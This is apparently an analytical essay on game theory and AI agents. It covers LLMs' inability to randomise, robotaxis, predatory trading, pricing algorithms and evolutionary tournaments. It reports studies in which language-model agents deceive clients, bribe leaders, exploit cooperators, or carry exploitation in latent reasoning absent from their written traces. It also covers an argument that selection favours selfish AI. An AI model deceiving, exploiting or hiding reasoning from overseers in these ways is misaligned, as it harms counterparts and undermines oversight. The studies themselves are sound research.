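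Foster closely read 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku. In each, the model worked through the equilibrium mix, usually correctly, and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose top.

In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) supplied models with random moves so that they did not have to generate randomness themselves. Two players each have seven horses of different speeds and race one per round until they have used them all. The faster horse wins the round. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, and the program offered each model such a pick before every move. The two weaker models mostly ignored it, whatever their instructions. The three stronger ones followed it more often when the instructions explained that random play was the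 equilibrium, and mainly when they faced each other. Against the weaker models, they chose their own horses and usually won, whereas random play would only have broken even.

### Why random text is not a random strategy

A language model writes by drawing each word, or piece of a word, at random from a list of candidates with different probabilities. This does not necessarily make its choice of strategy random, because it may phrase its reasoning differently each time and still reach the same conclusion. Once the written reasoning favours "top", the final answer is almost certain to be "top".

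When a model answers without reasoning first, its choice depends partly on details irrelevant to the game. Gemma 4 picked whichever action Foster listed first in 78 per cent of such answers. Nemotron picked an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W.

Telling a model the exact probabilities does not help either. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. The models answered "0" almost every time when the stated probability of "1" was 49 per cent, and switched to "1" when it was just above 50 per cent. Foster found the same with newer models. After reasoning, Qwen and Gemma each gave the more likely answer in all 3,840 cases where the two probabilities differed.

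Raising a model's temperature setting makes its word choices more random, but does not produce the right mix of answers. At temperature *T*, the odds between two candidate answers are the odds at a temperature of 1, raised to the power 1/*T*. Odds of 99 to 1 fall to about 10 to 1 at a temperature of 2 and keep moving towards even odds as the temperature rises, whatever mix the game requires. Reducing them to 3 to 1 would take a temperature of about 4.2, but at a temperature of 2, about one in eight of Gemma's answers in Foster's game was already unusable.

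A model that can see its earlier choices tends instead to alternate between actions. Foster asked for an equal mix over ten decisions and showed each model what it had chosen so far. Five of the six models switched actions in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions, so a rival who always bet on a switch would have won most rounds. The totals looked like the equal mix requested, and all 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each action. A fair coin gives exactly five heads in ten tosses only about a quarter of the time.

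The problem is easy to fix when somebody knows the right probabilities. Given those probabilities and the random-number tool, all six models came within about three percentage points of the target on average, roughly the error that perfect randomising would produce in samples of that size. An owner could also have a few lines of ordinary code make the choice. Neither solution makes the agent opaque to its overseers, so the need to randomise gives a firm no reason to prefer a model they cannot understand.

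### Copies that share a weakness

Every customer of a popular model gets the same habits of play in matching pennies, whereas two human players have different ones. Foster compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, as if two customers had each sent a copy of the model to play. In the version with the largest prize and no tool, two copies playing as Row made the same choice in 90 to 99 per cent of pairs. In equilibrium they would agree half the time.

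The copies agree because they have the same weights, so the same prompt gives them the same probabilities, and these are close to 0 or 1. A rival can therefore learn a habit from one customer's agent and use it against another's, and it needs few observations to do so. A fair coin would give Row ten tops in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so a rival that has seen ten can be fairly sure of the bias, even if each came from a different customer's agent. Separate random draws would make the copies' choices independent, but only if the copies used them. Gemma's copies still agreed in 98 per cent of pairs when they had the tool.

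Foster calculated what an informed opponent could win but did not have one play. A real opponent would have to notice the pattern, and earlier models were not always good at that. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six earlier models play rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. One program repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one beats. On average, people finished about six wins ahead of this program, while the models finished about six behind. The models did better than people against another program with a fixed rule. Newer models may well spot such patterns more quickly, but until they do, a predictable agent may lose less in practice than Foster calculated.

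### When agents can see each other's rules

In theory, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma does better to show its decision rule than to hide it, because programs that read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round. Several recent experiments let language models see the other player's rule, reasoning or past actions, and the effects differ depending on which they see.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In another game, the programs collected coins on a grid and could hurt the other player by taking coins of that player's colour. Each program could read its opponent's code as it ran. After each of the ten matches, the models read their opponent's program and wrote a new one of their own. Some models were told only to maximise their score. Others were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting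 anyone, and a third group was allowed to deceive whenever it helped.

Every type did best against the cooperative agents but exploited them only moderately. The cooperative agents protected themselves by rewriting their programs to block tactics they had seen in the opponent's previous program. The deceptive agents gained little from deception.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate selection with replicator dynamics. In the coin game, the pure score maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where open code made cooperation possible, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. The researchers suggest that cooperation did better there because simple rules such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, are easy to write as code.

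Models also made mistakes when reading code. In a separate test, the researchers gave models 239 programs and asked whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88 per cent of the time, and models made more mistakes on programs that used random choices. In the matches, the programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match, then relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds.

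*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, holds 60 units and reads the other player's strategy, then either splits the money equally or keeps it all. Glass paired each of nine strategies with itself and with every other strategy, in both roles. Claude Opus 4.6 judged each case by applying the dictator's written strategy. Two other models judged the same cases and agreed with it at least 96 per cent of the time.

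A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with strategies that would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. All seven conditional strategies beat both always sharing (48.1) and always taking (40.4). Always sharing did poorly because four of the nine strategies took from it, including three that shared with other cooperators. Like CooperateBot, it gained no protection from its openness.

The poor result for always taking depends on how Glass values money. A player's utility from *v* units is ln(1 + *v*), so receiving a share raises the recipient's utility by 3.43, while giving one lowers the dictator's by only 0.68. If every unit counted equally, the dictator would lose as much as the recipient gained. Under the same decisions by the judge, always taking would then rank third of the nine, ahead of Mirror, and always sharing would rank last. In this tournament, conditional sharing beats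 unconditional sharing under either valuation, but its advantage over always taking depends on cooperation producing a surplus.

The model in this experiment only applied strategies it had been given, so the tournament provides little evidence about which strategy a model would choose for itself.

### A similarity score

Two agents that run on the same or similar models may have good reason to expect each other to make the same choice, without reading any code. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and had them play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a score, six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation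 at scores between 60 and 80 per cent.

The models' reasoning suggests that most of them were still trying to do well for themselves. Suppose A thinks B will make the same choice as A with probability *b* and will otherwise defect. With the payoffs in the first Prisoner's Dilemma table, A's expected payoff is 3*b* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so A cooperates if *b* is more than one third. GPT-5.4 mini rejected this argument and defected at every score, on the grounds that its choice could not influence B's. Philosophers disagree about which argument is right.

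Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved oddly, cooperating 70 per cent of the time when the score was 80, less as the score rose, and never at 100.

More worryingly, the source of the score mattered little. When the researchers said they had computed it from random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about as readily as before. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised these scores as noise, but even they sometimes cooperated at 100 per cent. A rival could supply a false score, get such a model to cooperate, and then defect against it.

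Language models may even cooperate less when they know which model the other player runs on. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) summarises a 2026 experiment in which Del Giudice and colleagues found this. Their result makes it harder to attribute the effect of similarity scores to a stable understanding of what copies have in common.

### When agents can see each other's reasoning

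None of these experiments let players read each other's reasoning as they played. Kundu and colleagues came closest. They showed a model another model's answers and reasoning on a set of test questions, asked it to rate how similar the two models were, and gave the players only the resulting score.

The models rated themselves as highly similar to almost everyone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, their actual answers differed so much that scores based on agreement produced almost no cooperation, and players achieved about 2 per cent of the gain available from full cooperation. When the models judged similarity themselves, players achieved 41 per cent if the models saw only answers and about 62 per cent if they also saw reasoning.

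The models cooperated more when they were shown each other's reasoning, but apparently because it made them overestimate how similar they were. Models trained on similar data may explain themselves in similar ways even when they decide differently. An agent could also write reassuring reasoning and then defect.

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when nobody intends to mislead. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) estimates which words a model was likely to produce at intermediate stages of its computation. In 74 per cent of rounds, words about exploitation ranked among the top candidates at these stages but never appeared in the written reasoning. An overseer who read only the text would have missed them. However, a word can rank highly without having caused the model's decision.

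### When agents can see past actions

Tirapongprasert and colleagues had a small DeepSeek reasoning model play 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against five scripted opponents. The model saw only the payoffs and the moves in the last ten rounds. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers measured how likely it was to name each type of opponent and how likely it was to defect.

Its record of past moves led the model to exploit an opponent that always cooperated. In the first ten rounds, the model put an average probability of 65 per cent on the correct description of the opponent and 60 per cent on defecting. In the last ten, the averages were 100 and 98 per cent. Within a round, the model usually settled on what its opponent was like before it settled on a move. In one round, it turned to defection only about five sentences after concluding that the opponent had always cooperated.

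Defecting is the best reply to an opponent that always cooperates, but cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat. Yet the model's probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 55 per cent in the first ten rounds to 73 per cent in the last ten. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as an opponent that always defects. When it identified tit-for-tat correctly, it tended to cooperate.

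Once the model was defecting, tit-for-tat still did better than the unconditional cooperator, earning 1 a round instead of 0. But it lost most of the benefit of cooperation because its moves did not make its rule clear. Mirror, which follows much the same principle, won Glass's tournament when everybody could read the rule itself. A conditional cooperator may therefore gain more from publishing its rule than from publishing its record, though one small model's mistakes are weak evidence for this.

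Public records can also spread bad behaviour. Baltaji and Varshney ran 4,320 games in which five copies of a model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, each received ten points a round for 15 rounds. Players could keep their points or put them into a common pool. Each point in the pool gave every player between 0.3 and 0.7 points, depending on the version, so the contributor lost points but the group gained. One player, the leader, could fine the others. In most versions, the others could offer the leader private payments.

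Among Luna's players, such payments worked as bribes. Without disclosure, a leader told only to maximise its own earnings imposed an average fine of 7.7 points on members who contributed nothing, but only 1.8 if they had offered a payment. Leaders told to put the group first imposed smaller fines but gave a similar discount. Haiku's members rarely offered payments and got no comparable leniency when they did.

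In half the games, the researchers showed everyone a record of past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and fines. In some games, they replaced one member with a scripted free rider, which contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. The table shows how the group's total earnings changed when the record was public.

| Leader's instructions | Luna, ordinary members | Luna, with free rider | Haiku, ordinary members | Haiku, with free rider |
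|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own earnings | −7.3% | −15.2% | +3.7%* | −4.5% |
| Maximise group earnings as well | −1.5%* | −12.4% | +0.8%* | −6.1% |
| Put group earnings first | −2.0%* | −3.5%* | +9.1% | −8.6% |

*Not statistically significant.

Disclosure clearly helped in only one of the 12 cases, in which members rarely offered bribes and the leader put the group first. It did the most harm where a free rider was present and Luna's leaders were not told to put the group first. Publishing the record led even Luna's ordinary members to at least triple the payments they offered. They could see that bribery worked, and the leader still gave a discount for it after disclosure.

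Haiku's members did not turn to bribery, but with a free rider present, disclosure cut their contributions by as much as 38 per cent. Baltaji and Varshney attribute this to members seeing the free rider contribute nothing, even when the leader fined it. If so, these members were acting as conditional cooperators, whose contributions depend on what others do. This strategy protects against exploitation in a two-player game, but in a group it can spread the damage, because a member who contributes less to avoid being exploited also gives less to those who are still contributing.

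Members in these games also could not replace a corrupt leader. Baltaji and Varshney cite an experiment by Seyedin and colleagues in which agents elected their leaders and full disclosure of results made those leaders keep their promises. A public record may do more good when its readers can act on it.

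## Predictable machines on roads and in markets

People who can see how an agent behaves may use that knowledge to keep it honest or to exploit it. Self-driving taxis, investment funds and online shops are a better guide to the risk of exploitation than laboratory markets of language-model agents. They have behaved predictably for years among people with time and money at stake, whereas the laboratory games are short and nobody's income depends on finding an agent's habits.

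### Cars that always give way

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats crossing the road as a game of Chicken. A pedestrian who steps out saves time but risks injury. Few drivers want to hit anyone, but any driver might be drunk or distracted, so the pedestrian in the model lets human drivers pass first. If the car is self-driving, the pedestrian crosses, knowing it will stop.

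Even a slight doubt about whether a car will stop can keep a pedestrian on the kerb. Suppose that waiting takes 10 seconds and that being hit is as bad as losing a million seconds. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the risk of being hit is below one in 100,000. A pedestrian may well think a human driver is more likely than that to fail to stop, but not a car that is known to yield. Human drivers therefore get their way partly because they are unreliable, which is an everyday example of useful unpredictability. But a company could hardly build this into a car on purpose, because a fleet that failed to brake for one in 100,000 of the people who stepped out would hit ten people for every million who did.

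Millard-Ball expected this disadvantage to slow the adoption of self-driving cars in cities. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compared riding in one to driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds. He considered remedies that would change the street rather than the car. Planners could put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws, or give the streets over to pedestrians.

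The model assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out. Evidence on whether they then behave as predicted is thin and mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey of 493 people, who were more willing to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers. However, *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that pedestrians yielded more often to automated vehicles, perhaps because they were unsure how the vehicles would respond. The survey measured intentions, and the other study's encounters came from a computer model, so neither shows how often people step in front of robotaxis on real streets.

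### Waymo's firmer driving

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began with very deferential cars. The reporter Katherine Bindley told NPR in *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a Waymo and a human driver reached a four-way stop at the same time, the Waymo would always let the human go first. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), one passenger recalled sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture.

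During 2025 Waymo made its cars "confidently assertive", in the words of Chris Ludwick, one of its product directors. He said the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. The cars became more likely to take their turn at a four-way stop and would cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery lorry. They also began to move off at crossings once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports.

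Most of these changes replace a habit of yielding with a firmer rule. Other drivers can learn that a Waymo will take its turn, just as they once learned that it would yield. David Margines, another Waymo product director, said an assertive driver is "more predictable" because it does what people expect of other drivers. He added in Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco* that the company had expected a trade-off between obeying every traffic law and getting passengers there in reasonable time, but had not found one.

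Waymo has an obvious interest in describing the change this way, and some of what witnesses saw was unpredictable. Bindley reports that one Waymo changed lanes without signalling and another made an illegal U-turn in front of the police. A man who had just walked past the front of a Waymo was startled when it started accelerating behind him. But nothing suggests that the company wanted these surprises, or that they got the cars through traffic any faster. The pedestrian was already out of the car's way, so startling him did not help it move sooner.

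The reports do not show how often people had been exploiting the old cars. Ludwick's explanation concerns traffic flow, and no one is taking advantage of a car stuck behind a furniture delivery. The change also did not remove all hesitation. In *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), Axios readers still described cars freezing at minor obstacles.

It is also unclear whether the firmer driving made the cars more dangerous. Waymo reports 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but that figure does not separate the newer software from the older. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that in November 2026 California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo recalled its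 fleet to correct their behaviour at closed freeway lanes and at junctions where police direct traffic. None of these reports links the problems to the firmer driving.

### A car that randomises

Soni and Fox (2026) also tested a deliberately unpredictable car in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. They used a model called Sequential Chicken, in which a car and a pedestrian approach the same point and each repeatedly chooses to go fast or slow. If only one slows down, the other passes first and the game ends. If both make the same choice, they get closer and choose again. In equilibrium, the probability that each slows down rises towards one half as they approach. This is a mixed strategy, so the car could publish its rule and still keep pedestrians unsure of its next move.

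Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a small vehicle that followed this rule. They were told that it would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to pass first. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the 572 recorded moments of conflict and the vehicle won 43 per cent. Soni and Fox did not test a car known always to yield, which would presumably have won very few. They also did not test a car with a fixed rule, such as going first whenever it would arrive first, so the result does not show that randomness works better than such a rule.

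For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and participants had to take tiny steps to match its speed. A person on board could stop it at any time. The model best fitted the participants' behaviour if they treated a collision as no worse than losing three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that participants may have been avoiding the discomfort of being so close to the vehicle, and that they trusted the person on board to prevent injury.

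If discomfort is the only penalty, the car has to refuse to yield much more often. A pedestrian who would lose one second by waiting and three by getting too close should wait only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the car will keep going. Refusing to yield that often is safe at very low speeds but not at the speed of city traffic.

The person on board had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved said they had been testing whether the vehicle would be stopped, and that they would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. The sample is tiny, but this is direct evidence of people taking advantage of a machine they knew could not hit them.

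### Trades that everyone can see coming

On a financial exchange, rivals can profit from knowing a machine's next move even if it never yields to anyone. Suppose a fund has to sell a large holding on a known date. In Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen's 2005 theory of predatory trading, other traders sell first and push the price down. The fund then sells at the lower price, and the others buy back what they sold.

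Under the opposing theory, the fund should announce its sale. Admati and Pfleiderer (1991) give two reasons in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*. An announcement can show buyers that the seller doesn't know bad news, which they might otherwise suspect, and it gives them time to gather. Admati and Pfleiderer find that announcing typically lowers the announcer's trading costs, though other traders may gain or lose.

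*Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* (Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues, 2015) combines the two theories in one model. The outcome depends on how long each sale keeps the price down. In the paper's example, the price starts at $100 and a fund sells 20 units, each of which lowers the price by 5 cents. Rivals who know about the sale can trade before, during and after it. The table shows the price the fund receives.

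| Effect of each sale on the price | No rivals | One rival | Many competing rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone by the next period | $99.00 | $99.33 | $99.67 |
| Permanent | $99.00 | $98.67 | $99.00 |

In both rows, the single rival sells before the fund does and then buys from the fund during its sale. The early selling does no harm and the buying helps if the price recovers quickly, but if it never recovers, the early selling hurts the fund more than the buying helps. The fund breaks even when about 76 per cent of the price effect survives into the next period. Competition helps the fund because rivals who bid against each other give up their profit.

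Bessembinder and colleagues then tested the theory on the United States Oil Fund, which tracks the oil price by holding futures, contracts to buy oil at a later date. Each month it has to sell the contracts that are about to expire and buy the next ones. It publishes the dates of these trades, and anyone can estimate their size from its assets. By February 2009 it was selling 85,055 contracts in a day, 16 per cent of the market's volume in them. A trader told the Wall Street Journal that it was very easy to profit from the fund.

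The researchers had records of individual accounts for 12 of these monthly trades, from March 2008 to February 2009. On the fund's trading days, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was slightly narrower than on nearby days, and more accounts offered to trade. For the contracts the fund was buying, the number of accounts offering to trade rose from 860 to 1,416. Some traders sold the expiring contracts ahead of the fund, but they tended to buy from it on the day it traded, as the model predicts when prices recover quickly. The predatory pattern, in which traders trade alongside the fund on that day, did not become more common.

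The fund still paid about 0.25 per cent each time it switched contracts, or 3 per cent a year. Bessembinder and colleagues consider this moderate for trades of that size. But they could not observe what the fund would have paid had it kept its dates secret, so part of the 3 per cent may be the cost of being predictable. They also cite conflicting evidence from other funds. One study found large profits from trading ahead of a popular commodity index, while another found little or no effect on prices.

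Everyone knew which day the oil fund would trade, but the exact timing in the market stayed hidden. The fund used contracts that guaranteed it the day's closing price, and its counterparties chose when to trade in the market. A rival therefore could not easily sell seconds before they did, when the price would have no time to recover. As with the airport patrols, the fund gained from publishing one part of its plan while another stayed hidden.

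A fund that trades on private information has more reason to hide its plans, since announcing them would reveal what it knows. Some funds without such information also prefer secrecy. When Vanguard moved one of its emerging-markets funds to a new index, it kept the exact timing from investors to protect the fund from traders who might trade ahead of it.

### Pricing rules that discourage price cuts

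In retail pricing, a company can profit because rivals correctly predict how its software will respond. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) study online retailers that differ in how often they can change prices. A shop whose software responds to every rival price within the hour has in effect committed itself to a rule. A slower shop expects that response and knows a price cut won't win many customers for long, so it has less reason to make one.

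To see who gains, suppose two shops with no costs sell similar products. Each sells 28 units, minus 3 for every dollar of its own price, plus 2 for every dollar of its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $7. Now suppose one shop is slow and sets its price first, while the fast shop's software always replies with the most profitable price.

| | Slow shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's price | Fast shop's profit |
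|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices set at the same time | $7.00 | $147 | $7.00 | $147 |
| Fast shop replies by rule | $8.00 | $149 | $7.33 | $161 |

The slow shop raises its price because it can count on the fast shop to follow part of the way. Both earn more, and the fast shop gains more because it is also cheaper. Customers pay about 9 per cent more per unit on average. The shops need no secret agreement, and neither has to understand anything about the other beyond its pricing rule.

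Erratic pricing would not have the same effect. If the fast shop set its price at random between $6 and $8, the slow shop would plan for the average and charge $7, as before. The fast shop would earn about $146, slightly less than if it had charged $7 every time.

Brown and MacKay's data on allergy medicines at five large American online retailers fit this account, since the retailers that changed prices most often also charged less than slower ones for the same products. Using a model of what the retailers would otherwise have charged, Brown and MacKay estimate that the pricing technology raised average prices by about 5 per cent. Part of the price gap between fast and slow retailers may have other causes, since a retailer with fast software may also have cheaper warehouses or different customers.

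### What others could predict, and who could respond

| Machine | What others could predict | Who could respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that always gives way | A willingness to yield | Pedestrians and other drivers | They can go first every time |
| Oil fund | A move: its date, direction and approximate size | Many competing traders | More offers to trade, but a cost of about 3 per cent a year |
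| Fast online retailer | A rule for answering rivals' prices | Slower retailers | Less price-cutting, and higher prices for customers |

Others can exploit the deferential car most clearly because they can predict that it will not resist. GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended war games for the same reason. The retailer's software is at least as easy to predict, but a rival who acts on the prediction does best by competing less. How the oil fund fares depends on its market. Announcing its dates could have cost it money if only one or two traders had been able to exploit them and prices had also recovered slowly.

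The comparison is less reliable because the owners in these cases chose how predictable to be. The oil fund could announce its trades safely because they revealed no private information, and a fund that lost heavily by announcing its trades would probably have stopped doing so or closed. Machines that have stayed predictable for years are therefore likely to be the ones that lost little by it. Waymo also updates its software regularly, so a change in how other drivers treat its cars could have several causes. It could learn more by running the deferential and the assertive software on randomly chosen cars at the same junctions and recording who goes first.

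## Whether competition selects against transparency

Waymo made its cars drive more assertively by rewriting the software for its whole fleet, which required no competition between rival cars. The last two claims in the argument for unreadable agents are about a less deliberate process, in which people copy whatever earns more, often without knowing why, and transparent agents gradually disappear.

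### Hawks, Doves and the freedom to refuse

Biologists study such processes with the Hawk-Dove model, in which agents meet in random pairs to contest a prize, here worth 4. A Hawk always fights for it. A Dove shares it with another Dove and gives it up to a Hawk. When two Hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other loses 10 from injury, so each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3.

| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
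|---|---|---|
| **Hawk earns** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove earns** | 0 | 2 |

A single Hawk among Doves earns 4 per meeting while the Doves earn 2, so owners who copy success will copy the Hawk. If Hawks make up a share *h* of the population, a Hawk earns 4 − 7*h* on average and a Dove earns 2 − 2*h*. The reckless Hawks therefore spread until *h* reaches 0.4, where the two payoffs are equal, and stop because any more Hawks would do worse than the Doves. Every agent then earns 1.2 on average, compared with 2 in a population of only Doves.

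Recklessness can therefore spread even though it leaves everyone worse off, including the reckless. But the Doves remain the majority.

The model also gives agents no way to decline a meeting, whereas firms can usually deal with someone else. Suppose that Doves recognise a Hawk in advance with probability *r* and walk away. Both then get nothing, which is all the Dove would have got by staying. A Hawk now earns an average of 4(1 − *r*) per meeting with a Dove, and the Hawks' share of the population settles at (2 − 4*r*)/(5 − 4*r*), or at zero once *r* reaches one half.

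| Chance that Doves recognise a Hawk | Final share of Hawks | Everyone's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 50% or more | 0% | 2 |

Doves need to recognise only half the Hawks to remove the Hawks' advantage, but they also need someone else to deal with. A supplier with one large customer may have to accept bad terms even when it knows the customer is a Hawk.

When partners can refuse to deal, an exploiter does best by hiding what it is. Suppose Doves recognise 80 per cent of Hawks that flaunt their recklessness but only 20 per cent of those that imitate Doves. The first Hawk to arrive would earn an average of 0.8 per meeting by flaunting and 3.2 by imitating. In an open market, the successful exploiter would therefore look like an unusually honest agent. The madman of Cold War strategy could advertise his recklessness because his rivals could not choose to deal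 with someone else.

Honest agents would then gain from proving that they are honest, and their partners would gain from demanding proof. The programs that Duclaux and colleagues simulated came to cooperate in this way once they could read enough about each other.

### Evolutionary tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put language models into populations with classic strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of the seven tournaments began with two copies each of ten simple programs, one OpenAI model and one Google model. Every agent played every other. After each phase, the researchers multiplied the number of each type of agent by the square of the ratio of its score to the average, so a type that scored 20 per cent above average grew by about 44 per cent. They then rounded the results and kept the total constant.

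The models saw the earlier moves in each match and knew the chance that the match would end after any given round. They explained nearly 32,000 decisions in writing. The table covers the three tournaments that used the more advanced models and added no new agents partway through. It shows how many copies of five types of agent remained after the last update.

| Type | 10% chance of ending each round | 25% chance | 75% chance |
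|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Bayesian program, which infers its opponent's strategy | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Random, which tosses a coin | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Random, the strategy closest to an erratic agent, died out in four of the seven tournaments. In another, the researchers kept reintroducing it. It survived in the two tournaments with a 25 per cent chance of ending, but the population hardly changed in either. A type with two copies needed to score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third, so rounding would have hidden smaller differences in score.

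In the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini defected 98 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini cooperated 96 per cent of the time. Both were extremely easy to predict, but Gemini took two-thirds of the population and GPT-4o mini died out. Selection worked against unprotected cooperation rather than predictability, and it would have worked against GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended crisis games. The Bayesian program's success in longer matches also suggests that predicting opponents can matter more than being hard to predict.

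The researchers ran each tournament only once, and Random did not exploit the uncertainty it created. More importantly, no agent could refuse a match and reputations did not carry over between matches, so Gemini could defect against everyone without losing partners.

Other institutions, such as contracts and reputation, change which models prosper. In *CoopEval* (2026), models played social dilemmas with such mechanisms, and cooperative outcomes rose to between 90 and 100 per cent when better-performing models became more common. In a public-goods game with contracts, Qwen-30B came second in an even mix of models but second-to-last once the population had adapted. An exploiter's early success can depend on victims that disappear as the population adapts. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that cooperative strategies kept an advantage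 in 10 of 12 combinations of newer models and prompts.

### Training to win an audience

Developers select behaviour every time they train a model on feedback. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when the feedback comes from an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news. A model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated people played by GPT-4o mini chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. Their second method, whose results appear below, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

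The trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.5 to 57.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and task. GPT-4o checked how often their messages were misleading or otherwise harmful.

| Problem, as a share of messages | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
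| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. The gain in persuasiveness also held with human judges, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

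Some of the increases are weak evidence, however. The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing highlighted in the paper's abstract is Llama's change from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and the untrained and trained models both scored 2.54 per cent in two of those checks, so the entire difference comes from the third. Qwen's social-media result is much firmer, since its rate of disinformation roughly tripled in every check.

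El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18 and 19 per cent on average relative to the untrained models. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

The simulated customers could not look up the products. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrication because they know things a pitch leaves out. GPT-4o caught the false claims by comparing each pitch with the product description, so although the models had become less honest with their audience, an overseer who had the facts could still detect the dishonesty.

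Bargaining agents show a similar effect. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, training a model only for its own payoff made it more deceptive, even though deception was not part of the reward and a penalty discouraged large departures from its original behaviour. When buyer and seller were trained together, they settled into a one-sided outcome that lost part of the gains from trade.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models bid for contracts by describing their abilities to a client that could not check them. After one session, each bidder reviewed it and rewrote its instructions. GPT-5, which had no instructions for or against deception, then won 48 per cent of contracts, up from 6 per cent, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64 to 78 per cent.

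The paper describes deception as evolutionarily stable, meaning that once it is common, rare alternatives could not spread. But the bidders revised their instructions only once, and the experiment had no population in which a strategy could spread. GPT-5's success also grew far more than its deception did, so better lies may explain only a small part of the increase.

### The natural-selection argument

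Such results fit a prediction about AI in general that Hendrycks (2023) made in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection requires only that variants exist, that they pass on their traits, and that some spread more widely than others. AI agents will meet these conditions because developers build many versions and copy the successful ones. Hendrycks adds that competition between companies and between armies will weaken safety measures, so that selection will shape agents more than anyone's intentions do. Selection usually favours selfish traits, by which he means traits that spread an agent's influence at people's expense, whether or not the agent intends harm.

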